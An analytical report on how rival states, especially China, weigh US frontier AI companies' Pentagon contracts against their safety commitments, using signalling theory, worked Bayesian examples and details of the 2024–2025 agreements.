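# How rival states read US frontier AI companies' military contracts and safety statements

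## The agreements, the safety statements and the question

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Four American ones, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, took on work for the US military in 2024 and 2025. By then all four had signed voluntary safety commitments at an international summit, and OpenAI's leaders had asked for a global authority with the power to inspect AI developers. Foreign governments can read both the safety statements and the contract announcements. The question is how rival states, above all China, interpret the two together, and in particular whether they give the military work more weight than the statements.

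OpenAI shows the contrast most plainly. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published on 22 May, its chief executive Sam Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful AI systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities around the world. Its AI counterpart would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. About eighteen months later, OpenAI agreed to work on anti-drone defences with Anduril, a maker of drones and military command software. The companies' announcement, *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), described an "accelerating race between the United States and China" and warned of adversaries who "would use AI to threaten other countries". The 2023 essay had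 not mentioned China, though the kind of authority it proposed would hardly work without Chinese participation.

Strictly speaking, the two documents are compatible. Altman and his colleagues did not promise in 2023 to stay out of defence work, and the nuclear analogy allows for it, since several of the states that govern the IAEA have nuclear arsenals. OpenAI's policies did once ban military and warfare uses, but the company removed that wording nearly a year before the Anduril deal, according to AFP's *OpenAI to partner with military defense tech company* (2024).

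### The agreements

The record for 2024 and 2025 consists of four announcements. "The Pentagon" here means the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025.

- On 7 November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir, the latter a data-analysis company with a large defence business, announced with Amazon Web Services that US intelligence and defence agencies would have access to Anthropic's Claude models, including in classified environments.
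- On 4 December 2024 Anduril and OpenAI announced their partnership, under which they planned to train AI models on Anduril's data about drone threats.
- On 16 June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI an agreement to build prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains", in the words of the notice on the procurement database HigherGov, with a value of up to $200 million, of which, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported, it committed just under $2 million at the outset.
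- On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million.

Anthropic and Palantir described their work as processing large amounts of data, spotting trends and reviewing documents, with officials keeping the authority to decide, while OpenAI's June award extends to warfighting. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, promised the US government and its allies an "asymmetric AI advantage", and Doug Matty, who then headed the CDAO, spoke of "strategic advantage over our adversaries". Neither named a country. Of the four announcements, only the one from Anduril and OpenAI named China.

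### What the companies asked for, and what became of it

Under OpenAI's 2023 proposal, companies would first voluntarily adopt some of a future international authority's requirements, individual countries would then impose them, and the authority itself would come last. The essay also suggested an agreement to limit how fast frontier AI capability could grow each year. No such authority exists, but OpenAI has kept returning to the idea. On 19 February 2026, Altman told an audience in New Delhi that the world "may need something like the IAEA" to coordinate on AI, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation*. Eight days later, according to Fortune (2026), he announced a new agreement with the Pentagon on the use of OpenAI's models.

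Over the following months OpenAI began to back US leadership of the proposed body. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) quoted Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, as saying in May that the company would support a body led by the United States, with China as a member. In June Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that an international organisation should be able to slow frontier development when necessary, and Gizmodo noted that Anthropic had spoken in favour of a slowdown a week earlier. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported that in July Altman used the *Financial Times* to call for a "US-led international forum" that would make the technology available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules. The 2023 proposal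 would have made any developer above the threshold, American or foreign, answer to an international inspectorate, whereas the July 2026 proposal would have the United States, one of the two main competitors, lead the forum and would offer access to the technology as a reward for joining. A Chinese official could reasonably regard these as different proposals, regardless of any military contract.

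Anthropic's main public commitment, the Responsible Scaling Policy it published in September 2023, concerned its own conduct. If a model crossed a specified level of capability, Anthropic would apply stricter safeguards. If it could not put them in place in time, it would pause development and deployment. The policy's link to cooperation was indirect, in that Anthropic hoped the thresholds would give other companies and governments a reason to act together.

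On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that its evaluations had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company acting alone might be unable to implement some of the higher safeguards. The new version of the policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. The recommendations now include the level of protection against model theft by hostile states that the old policy had scheduled for more capable systems. Existing safeguards stayed in force, and Anthropic added regular public reports on the risks from its models.

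Anthropic gave up less than the headline suggests, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI. They point out that the old policy had always contained an escape clause. At first it applied only in an extreme emergency, but from the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one that a company would not follow. They also report that some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let the commitment look more binding than it was. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which is true of any company and much weaker than a promise to pause.

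The widest commitment is the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), dated 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, undertook to publish safety frameworks, to define the point at which risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. Outsiders can easily check whether companies have published frameworks, and they largely have. Williams and Freund count eleven companies besides Anthropic with frameworks of this kind. The promise not to develop or deploy a model is harder to check, because each company sets its own thresholds and an outsider would see the promise being kept only if a company announced that it had stopped.

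Anthropic's change fits poorly with that second half. The Seoul text lets companies revise their approach if they explain the change publicly, which Anthropic did. It is debatable whether that permission covers removing the pause, but a foreign reader inclined to suspicion will give the question little thought.

The most recent statements go further than any of these. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. Altman also said that shared US–Chinese standards and testing would be "a wonderful accomplishment", as quoted in *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize* (Ma, 2026). On 23 September, he and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed the UN Security Council. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow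 down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Altman wanted common standards for testing and human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. At the end of November, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) described a proposal by Altman and Brockman that the laboratories agree on limits to superintelligence, with safeguards required before each step up.

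It is too early to say whether the companies will keep to this. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) observed that both firms had released new models since their first calls for a slower pace. The releases broke no promise, because both CEOs had said they would slow down if they recognised a threat, a condition that leaves them a lot of discretion.

### Words, costs and bricks

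Economists and political scientists call anything a person says or does a signal if others draw conclusions from it about that person's plans. Suppose a woman fears that her neighbour means to build an extension that will take the light from her garden. If he tells her that he has no intention of building, that signal is cheap talk, because he could say it just as easily if it were false, though it may well be true.

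Now suppose he signs a covenant giving up his right to build. His signature is a costly signal because a man with no plans to build would lose little by signing, while a man who had already hired an architect would lose a great deal and probably refuse. It therefore distinguishes him from the sort of neighbour she fears. Both the remark over the fence and the covenant are attempts at reassurance, which means convincing her that he will not take advantage of her.

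Then one morning a lorry delivers two pallets of bricks to his drive. She learns something from them because he ordered them for his own use, rather than to tell her anything. Behaviour of this kind is an index. It is informative because it is tied to what a person wants or is able to do, whether or not he meant it as a message.

Most of the safety statements are cheap talk in this sense, though they may still be sincere. Anthropic's old commitment to pause was easy to make but would have been expensive to keep, and Williams and Freund think that an actual pause would have been a credible signal that the company took the risks seriously. Altman appealed to the same logic when he told the Security Council that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past". But when outsiders cannot observe a slowdown, they have only the company's word for it. Altman also asked for standards that countries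 could verify, which would partly fix this problem if anyone acted on his request.

The military agreements seem to have been signed for the work itself rather than to send a message to rival states. OpenAI did not need a deal with Anduril to send Beijing a message, and the Pentagon pays for the work it orders, so it is hard to see the deals as a sacrifice made to gain credibility. They are informative mainly because a company determined to stay out of military work would not have signed them. But the work may be defensive or have civilian uses. An anti-drone system protects soldiers from attack, and a model that summarises documents is as useful to a tax office as to an army. How far an agreement should shift an observer's beliefs depends on how likely the company would have been to sign it if the observer's fears were groundless.

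### Three things a rival might infer

In the garden example, the person offering reassurance owns the house and decides what gets built. An AI company that calls for international limits can truthfully say it would rather not build, but the decision rests largely with the government. A rival state that reads about a military contract may therefore be drawing conclusions about three separate matters.

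An observer may be judging whether Altman meant what he wrote in 2023, but the contracts are weak evidence of OpenAI's motives. The Anduril release is consistent with a company that wants an international inspectorate and also wants the United States to stay ahead until one exists. It is equally consistent with a company that talks about cooperation for the sake of its reputation. An observer who settled on the second explanation years ago will learn little from a contract.

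Sincerity does not give a company the power to bind its government. On 22 September 2026, the day before Altman and Amodei spoke, President Trump told the United Nations that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, ABC News reported. The companies' staff seem to accept that the authority lies with the government. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They addressed the request to the government because no single company could meet it.

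The companies may still have influence. Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, expected industry recommendations to weigh heavily in the American approach to China on AI risk. A military contract could raise or lower a rival's estimate of this influence. The rival might decide that a Pentagon supplier can influence the Pentagon's decisions, and so give its safety proposals more attention, or that the supplier takes the Pentagon's orders. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, which apparently led to the company losing its government work, is better evidence on this question than the wording of any announcement.

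Finally, a company's contract is an indirect way to learn the US government's own intentions when the Pentagon publishes why it wants the technology. Chinese planners presumably assumed before July 2025 that the American military would buy the best AI it could get. They may have learned from the awards that it could get all four leading suppliers at once, and rather quickly, but that is evidence of capability more than of intent.

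These judgements can differ. An official in Beijing might think Altman sincere but irrelevant, and so give OpenAI's proposals no weight for reasons unrelated to the contracts.

### What one should observe

If rival states give the contracts more weight than the statements, we would expect their officials and analysts to cite the contracts as a reason to discount the companies' safety proposals. We would also expect their governments to act differently as a result, for example by imposing sanctions on the companies, keeping them out of discussions, or taking a harder line in negotiations over AI.

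Citation is the easiest of these to find and the least reliable, because a government may quote an embarrassing contract without having changed its mind. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* observes that it suits Beijing to present American AI governance as chaotic. Discounting a safety statement is better evidence, provided that the military contracts are the reason for it. Some of the Chinese commentators in the same analysis took Anthropic's retreat from its commitment to pause as proof that state priorities always defeat company ethics. They were discounting a safety statement, but they cited a policy change that Anthropic had attributed to competitors, the political climate and the limits of its tests. They could have cited it even if no company had ever signed a military contract.

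Comparisons over time could help separate the causes. OpenAI proposed an IAEA for AI in May 2023, before any of the four agreements, and Altman repeated the proposal in nearly the same words in February 2026, after all of them. If the contracts matter, the proposal should have met a colder reception in China the second time. The later proposals for an American-led body are a poorer test, because Beijing has an obvious reason to dislike them that is unrelated to the Pentagon. Comparing the companies with each other is harder still, because the Pentagon announced its awards to all four on the same day. Only Anthropic's break with the Pentagon in 2026 offers much contrast.

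Changes in a state's conduct would matter most, but they are the hardest to trace to a cause. Governments keep their intelligence assessments secret, so a state might weigh the contracts heavily and never mention them. It might also complain about them loudly but keep negotiating with Washington as before, in which case the contracts would have given it a talking point without changing its conduct.

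## Theory: when an action tells a rival more than a statement

An action is better evidence than a statement only if a sender with different intentions would have acted differently. In signalling models, the observer does not know the sender's intention, which is called the sender's type. The sender compares what it would gain from being believed with what it would lose by acting. If there are two types and the loss exceeds the gain for only one, whether the sender acts shows its type. If acting is worthwhile for both, senders of both types act and the observer learns nothing.

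Some invented prices illustrate the condition in the case of the neighbour who might build an extension. Suppose the woman's goodwill is worth £1,000 to him, and signing a covenant would cost him nothing if he has no plans to build and £50,000 if he does. He would sign only if he had no plans. Now suppose he gives £500 to her favourite charity instead. He would pay that for £1,000 of goodwill whether or not he planned to build, so she learns nothing about his plans from the gift, even though it cost him money. A man who plans to build may well gain more from her trust than an honest man would, because a trusting neighbour will not think to object to his planning application. If her trust is worth £10,000 to the builder and £1,000 to the honest man, the builder will match any gift the honest man is willing to make.

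A state's credible signal need not cost an honest sender anything, but it must be one that would be costly for a dishonest sender (Yoder 2026, *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*). Political scientists took this idea from economics. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, traces it to Michael Spence's work in the 1970s on how sellers convey the quality of their products.

In 1970 the political scientist Robert Jervis drew a related distinction between signals and indices. As Snyder (2000) summarises it in *Robert Jervis*, signals take little effort or money to send, while indices are too costly or too much a part of the actor's make-up to fake. Snyder equates the pair with what scholars now call cheap talk and costly signals. The match is loose, which matters for military contracts, because an index can be informative even when the actor profits from it, provided that an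 actor with other aims would have had less use for it. The bricks on the neighbour's drive were an index, though he may have spent no more on them than he wanted to. An index can also mislead, and Jervis studied how governments manipulate indices.

### Four ways to pay

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can tie their hands, for instance with a public commitment that voters would punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by spending money in advance, as when they mobilise troops. An honest leader avoids the penalty for breaking a commitment by keeping her word, but honest and dishonest leaders both bear sunk costs. Real cases tend to mix the two. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) notes that mobilisation costs money whatever happens next and also raises the chance of winning a war,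 which ties the leader's hands by making fighting more attractive.

Quek noticed that Fearon's two mechanisms differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether that cost depends on its later actions. A sender incurs sunk costs when it signals, whatever it does afterwards, but incurs tied-hands costs later and only if it reneges. Combining these two properties gives four mechanisms, so Quek added instalment costs and reducible costs to Fearon's pair. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies all four to AI and is the source of the examples in the table.

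| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in facilities for testing models |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes: a sender who keeps the promise can offset them | Investment in more interpretable models |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: only a sender who breaks the promise pays | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |

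Quek's example is an American nuclear base on an ally's soil. Construction is a sunk cost, but the United States must also keep guarding and running the base, at roughly $260 million a year for one with twenty warheads. When the base has only been announced, the United States has not yet spent the money. The observer has to judge whether it will, and if the United States could stop paying, the signal needs some further commitment behind it. A Pentagon award with a high ceiling and little money committed is a signal of this weaker kind, if it counts as a signal at all. In Quek's experiments, all four signaling mechanisms made a sender more credible when costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when costs were low.

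CSET defines costly signals as those whose sender will lose something if it backs down. This definition fits tied hands better than sunk costs, which the sender has already incurred whether or not it backs down. Anthropic's old promise to pause worked, if it worked at all, by tying the company's hands, because the company would lose trust by dropping it. Anthropic did drop it and lost trust, but it is unclear how much this hurt the company, and therefore how much the promise had been worth as a signal.

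### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

It is easier for a state to look ready to fight than to look harmless. Yoder observes that a government that intends to defend an island gets some use from the troops it sends there, while a bluffing government pays for troops it will never use. The expense therefore hurts the bluffer more. A state that wants to reassure its rival has few actions available that would burden an insincere state more than a sincere one.

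Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that reassurance can still work, provided that trustworthy actors are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* support the direction of the effects he predicted. But his condition can fail if an untrustworthy state accepts the same risk because it expects a large gain, or if a trustworthy state refuses it because the danger is too great.

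Yoder argues that trustworthy states often refuse to make large gestures of reassurance. Scholars usually recommend cutting one's forces, forgoing easy expansion, signing arms control agreements and doing without offensive weapons even when they are the most efficient. Each of these leaves even a well-meaning state more exposed to its rival or to third parties, so it prefers small gestures, which a hostile state can copy. Tying hands, which means making a public commitment that voters would punish a leader for breaking, helps less with reassurance than it does in a crisis. Voters are much less likely to punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary than for backing down from a threat.

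The same reasoning applies to a company, with competitors in place of hostile armies. A company that refuses military work or slows its research falls behind competitors that do neither, however sincere its safety statements are. If sincere companies often sign military contracts for this reason, a contract is only weak evidence that a company's safety statements are insincere.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines what happens when the untrustworthy state expects to gain a lot by exploiting its advantage. In the paper's game, one state is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI. It may be restrained, in which case it would gain nothing by using the advantage against its rival, or aggressive, in which case it would gain V. It first gives up m to send a signal. The rival then decides whether to launch a preventive war, in which each side would lose c. If there is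 no war, the first state obtains its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

Suppose first that the state must pay m in advance. A restrained state will pay at most c, because avoiding the war is all it gains. An aggressive state avoids the same war and also gains V, so it will pay any sum that a restrained state would. As with the builder's charitable gift, a rival can't use an advance payment to tell the two apart.

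A tied-hands signal instead imposes a penalty m only if the state exploits its advantage. When m is at least as large as V, even an aggressive state leaves its rival alone. Both types accept this condition, so the rival still doesn't know which type it faces, but it is safe either way. For the two types to behave differently, Patell and Guest have to assume that an aggressive state would rather fight at once than hold the advantage and never use it, and the penalty then has to be at least V + c. They doubt that ordinary damage to a country's reputation would come close to V if AI gave that country overwhelming power.

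Their result shows that a rival can gain security from a constraint without learning anything about anyone's character. The international inspectorate that OpenAI proposed in 2023 would constrain American developers even if Altman had proposed it cynically, while a speech by Altman does not constrain the Pentagon, even if he is sincere.

Signals can also go out of date. A weak state may cooperate because it has no choice, and Yoder thinks this is one reason Americans found Chinese intentions so hard to read in the early 2000s. In Patell and Guest's scenario, the United States is about to gain power, so Chinese observers would have the same difficulty with American assurances. Officials also leave office, and those who stay may want more once they can get it. A company statement from 2023 is open to similar doubts, even if it was sincere when written.

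### When words are enough

Cheap talk can still be informative. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, considers threats that may damage the whole relationship between two states. A state that cares little about the matter in dispute will not want to risk this, so its rival can learn something from a threat even when it is only words. Yoder describes another model of Trager's, in which a state bargaining over two issues can credibly say which one matters more to it, because saying so gives up its chances on the other. Yoder doubts that this works for reassurance, since a state with hostile aims has a strong incentive to misrepresent which issues are driving its behaviour.

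Public statements may be more credible when they reach two audiences at once. *Power Shifts, Multiple Audiences and Credible Reassurance* models a rising state facing two powers that want sufficiently different things from it. The state cannot publicly promise cooperation to both, so it has less to gain from lying to either.

American AI companies have two audiences, Washington and Beijing. OpenAI's announcement with Anduril spoke of a race against China, which suited Washington. Altman also risked little there when he called in July 2026 for a forum under American leadership. A Pentagon supplier takes a larger risk if it asks for international inspections that would bind the Pentagon's own programmes, and that risk grows with its dependence on the Pentagon. A military contract can therefore make a later safety statement more informative to Beijing, as long as the statement contains something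 the Pentagon does not want to hear.

*Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* describes how markets could make a statement credible. Leaders can reveal a real intention to cooperate by announcing it, if businesses under strong competitive pressure then make sufficiently costly adjustments because they expect cooperation. A joint promise by AI companies to slow down might work this way if chipmakers cancelled factories in response. If the chipmakers kept building, a foreign observer could infer that they didn't expect a slowdown.

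### What a contract can reveal

A paid contract is an odd candidate for a costly signal because the company earns money by signing it. In a simple model, a company is either steadfast, meaning it would keep its use restrictions (the limits it sets on what the military may do with its models) even at a loss, or pliable, meaning it would give them up to keep the customer. The pliable company signs for the money. The steadfast company may sign too, since it receives the same money and may expect the customer to respect its limits, so the separation condition fails or nearly fails.

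Google and Meta, like OpenAI, once banned military use of their models but have since lifted their bans, according to the Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025). When most leading companies are willing to do military work, an observer cannot use that willingness to tell them apart. The observer also has to guess whether a company signed a military contract for revenue, for influence in Washington, or to help the United States have the stronger army. The last motive would give Beijing much more reason to worry. Yoder compares the problem of inferring motives to an algebraic expression with more than one unknown.

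A company that turns down paid work, or loses it by insisting on a limit, gives up money that a more compliant company would have kept. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon is therefore better evidence of its type than the agreements it signed earlier. Even a refusal is not proof, because the company may win customers and recruits who admire its stand. To that extent, its costs were reducible, in Quek's sense.

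A contract is more informative as an index. If the work succeeds, the American military gains a new capability, whatever the company intended. Yarhi-Milo, writing in *International Security*, notes that realists and signalling theorists agree on using an adversary's military capabilities to judge its intentions. Their prominent example is a unilateral cut in forces, which is good evidence of peaceful aims because a state planning an attack would be unlikely to make one. An increase is harder to interpret, because both states that fear an attack and states that are planning one buy weapons. This is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe.

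General-purpose AI makes the interpretation harder still. Hickey (2024), an OpenAI employee, argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that developers can repurpose civilian models for military tasks so easily that one state struggles to tell why another is building them. Similarly, Yoder argues that buying only defensive weapons reassures a rival only if the rival can tell them apart from offensive ones, which is often impossible for the leading weapons of the day. An observer of OpenAI's work with Anduril can see that its first application, shooting down drones, is defensive, but can't see what the next one will be.

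*Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) argues that the difficulty of telling civilian from military users depends on institutions as well as technology. A foreign government can rely less on the label "civilian" when private companies do more to serve the state's objectives and civilian industry works more closely with the military. Kot's case is American policy towards China. From the 1990s, US officials approved exports of sensitive technology to civilian users in China and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen its armed forces. As civilian and military users became harder to tell apart, Washington moved towards restricting exports of advanced technologies to the whole country.

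A Chinese official could apply the same reasoning to an American AI company with a Pentagon agreement and conclude that none of its work can safely be treated as civilian. Kot warns against generalising from his single case, and an American company is freer to refuse its government than a Chinese one. Still, US policymakers make this argument about Chinese companies, so it would be unsurprising for Chinese policymakers to apply it to American ones.

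### A worked example

How far should a signature change an observer's mind about a company? The numbers that follow are purely illustrative. Suppose that he begins with a belief of 0.40 that the company is steadfast. He thinks that a steadfast company would sign a military contract with probability 0.70 and a pliable one with probability 0.95. When the company signs, Bayes's rule gives his new belief:

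(0.40 × 0.70) / (0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.95) = 0.28 / 0.85 ≈ 0.33

The likelihood ratio, which is the act's probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, is 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. A ratio of 1 would have left his belief unchanged.

The company then issues a statement in favour of international cooperation on AI safety. The observer thinks a steadfast company would do this with probability 0.90 and a pliable one with probability 0.80. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.125, so his belief that the company is steadfast recovers only to about 0.36.

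No such statement could fully restore his belief to 0.40, which would take a likelihood ratio of about 1.36. The statement is weak evidence because pliable companies make it so often. If they issue it eight times out of ten, the ratio cannot exceed 1/0.80, or 1.25, even if every steadfast company issues it too.

A refusal would have been far more informative. Under the same assumptions, a steadfast company turns the contract down with probability 0.30 and a pliable one with probability 0.05. Because a steadfast company is six times as likely to refuse, a refusal would raise the observer's belief that the company is steadfast from 0.40 to 0.80.

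A different observer also starts with a 0.40 probability that the company is steadfast, but he thinks principled companies avoid working with armies. He expects a steadfast company to sign with probability 0.10 and a pliable one with probability 0.90. The signature alone lowers his estimate to about 0.07, and the later statement raises it only to 0.08.

Most of the disagreement about what the contracts prove comes from this difference. The two observers largely agree about pliable companies, but they disagree about whether a company with principles would work for its own country's military, and they cannot settle that question by looking at the contract.

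In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), Jervis suggested that people tend to overlook how well the evidence for their own theory also fits other theories. In his example, the British and the Norwegians detected German ships on the move before the attack on Norway in the Second World War, but expected them to try to break out into the Atlantic. The ships' initial course fitted an invasion equally well, but observers took it as confirmation of that expectation. Someone who has long thought of OpenAI as an arm of the American military may likewise take a Pentagon contract as confirmation.

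The example makes an important simplification by treating the contract and the statement as independent once we know the company's type. A company might issue a safety statement because a contract has drawn criticism, and pliable companies may be especially quick to do so. If repeated contracts were also independent, three signatures, each with a ratio of 0.74, would lower the first observer's estimate from 0.40 to about 0.21. But a company that has signed once will probably sign again for the same reasons, so the observer should give later signatures much less weight.

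### From the company to the government

A rival government cares about an AI company's character mainly because of what it implies for American conduct. Let q be the rival's belief that the company is steadfast, b the chance that a steadfast company could bind the US government to restraint, and r the chance that the government would show restraint without it. Restraint can come about because the government chooses it or, failing that, because a steadfast company manages to impose it:

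P(restraint) = r + (1 − r) · b · q

Suppose, again only for illustration, that r is 0.2 and b is 0.1. The probability of restraint is then 0.232 at q's starting value of 0.40, and 0.229 after the contract and the statement have moved q to 0.36. The harsher observer's q of 0.07 would give 0.206. Complete confidence in the company would raise the probability only to 0.28, and complete distrust would lower it only to 0.20. With these numbers, learning more about Sam Altman's sincerity could shift a rival's estimate by at most eight percentage points.

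The government's own intentions matter far more. A small change in r has about twelve times the effect of an equal change in q. If the Pentagon's account of why it wants the technology led a rival to lower r from 0.20 to 0.15, the probability of restraint would fall from 0.229 to about 0.18. A rival could therefore have good reason to take the awards seriously even if it cared very little about the companies that received them.

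The contract might also raise or lower b. If it led a rival to double b to 0.2, then with q at 0.36 the probability of restraint would be about 0.26, which is higher than before the company signed. If it led the rival to put b near zero, the company's character would have almost no effect on the result. There is some reason to keep b low, because it matters only when the government does not want to restrain itself, which is when a company would find it hardest to get its way.

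### One voice or many

The formula treats the company and the government as separate actors, but a foreign observer may not. Jervis's ninth hypothesis is that governments see the behaviour of others as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. Officials know from experience how much bargaining, misunderstanding and disobedience go into their own country's policies, but they see only the final policies of other countries and look for a rational plan behind them.

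In the late 1880s, for instance, the American and German governments were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents there behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's behaviour was official policy, so each became more suspicious of the other. Jervis mentions the same habit in labour disputes, where each side tends to believe that the other takes its orders from headquarters. He offered these ideas as hypotheses with examples, and it would be easy to find examples of governments that judged a rival's unity correctly.

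Chinese writing on AI contains at least one case that fits. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 study by Xiao on Chinese reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed human players at the board game Go. Xiao found that Chinese military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's capabilities with American state power, although AlphaGo was a game-playing program built by a London laboratory years before the Pentagon awards.

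An observer who thinks this way treats a contract as evidence about the government's plan, so it bears on r, the most important term in the formula. He sees a company's call for international cooperation as another message from the same government and discounts it as he would any rival's assurances. Even an open quarrel between the company and the Pentagon may look staged to him. He tends to give contracts more weight than safety statements without asking which required the greater sacrifice.

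Jervis also thought that governments generally overestimate the hostility of other states, partly because officials think it is safer to assume the worst. He thought this could be reasonable, because a government may prefer the risk of an unnecessary arms race to the risk of trusting an enemy.

When the Pentagon announces awards to all four leading companies on the same day, an observer is right to think that somebody planned it. That doesn't mean the same plan is behind everything the companies say and do.

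CSET looks at this mix of government and company signals from the sender's side. It calls sending more than one signal "multivalent signalling" and warns that the signals may reinforce or contradict one another. Compatible messages from officials and company leaders can make a commitment on AI more credible. But companies may have different interests from their home government and may think about costs differently, and some signals are unintentional.

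The American messages clashed in September 2026, when Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council a day after Trump had rejected global regulation. An observer who believes one authority directs both the US government and the companies would conclude from Trump's speech that the chief executives' proposals were worth very little. An observer who sees them as independent could conclude that the two men were sincere, since they were asking for something their own government had just refused. CSET recommends that policymakers discuss costly signals with competitors as well as allies, and practise sending them in tabletop exercises, so that each side can learn how the other would interpret them.

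## Contract documents: terms, money and costs to the firms

The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), the official notice of OpenAI's agreement, lists a ceiling (the maximum payment) of $200 million. It puts the obligation (the money committed at signing) at $1,999,998, almost exactly 1 per cent of the ceiling. Four weeks later Anthropic, Google and xAI received agreements with the same two figures. The four ceilings total $800 million and the four obligations just under $8 million. Identical sums for four different companies suggest that the Pentagon had a standard offer and had not yet priced any particular piece of work.

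### One OpenAI contract, announced twice

OpenAI almost certainly did not win a second award within a month, although CDAO's 14 July release named it alongside the other three companies. The Department of War's official list for that day, *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), includes agreements only with Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC. xAI's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* shows that AIQ Phase is xAI.

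The serial numbers also suggest that the June and July announcements cover the same OpenAI agreement. The number of OpenAI's June agreement ends in 0012, Google's in 0013, Anthropic's in 0014 and xAI's in 0015. DefenseScoop reported that a Pentagon official said the day after OpenAI's award that more partnerships of this kind were coming. OpenAI therefore had one agreement with one ceiling, and anyone who adds the two announcements together counts it twice.

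### The terms on the public record

The Pentagon's agreements appear in its daily contract notices. The two 2024 deals were partnerships between companies, and their public terms come mostly from press releases. The table also uses court papers from Anthropic's 2026 lawsuit against the government. The "impact levels" in the table are the Pentagon's security ratings for cloud systems. According to Fortune, level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information. Level 6 covers information classified up to secret, one step below top secret, according to *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS*.

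| | Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon, Nov. 2024 | Anduril and OpenAI, Dec. 2024 | OpenAI and the Pentagon, June 2025 | Anthropic, Google and xAI with the Pentagon, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Data analysis, document review, intelligence analysis | Detecting, assessing and responding to drones | Prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains" | The same |
| Network | Impact level 6 | Not given | Not given | Not given in the notices |
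| Duration | Not given | Not given | To July 2026, later extended to June 2027 | To July 2026 in the notices, two years in the award records |
| Ceiling | Not given | Not given | $200 million | $200 million each |
| Obligation at signing | Not given | Not given | $1,999,998 | $1,999,998 each |
| Use restrictions | Anthropic's usage policy, with exceptions for government | "Robust oversight", no list of banned uses | OpenAI's usage policies | Anthropic: as in 2024. Google and xAI: none in their announcements |
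| Exit | Palantir's customer can change or end its contract | Not given | Not given in the notice | Not given in the notices |

All four notices gave July 2026 as the expected completion date, but Anthropic announced a two-year agreement. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* and HigherGov's *HQ08832590013*, the database's records for Anthropic and Google, run to 14 July 2027, and HigherGov's *HQ08832590015* lists a two-year term for xAI.

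The same records list the potential value of these agreements as about $2 million, not $200 million. The database probably counts only the work the Pentagon has ordered, while the $200 million ceiling allows for further orders. Either way, the lower figure is the better guide to how much money had changed hands.

### How a prototype agreement works

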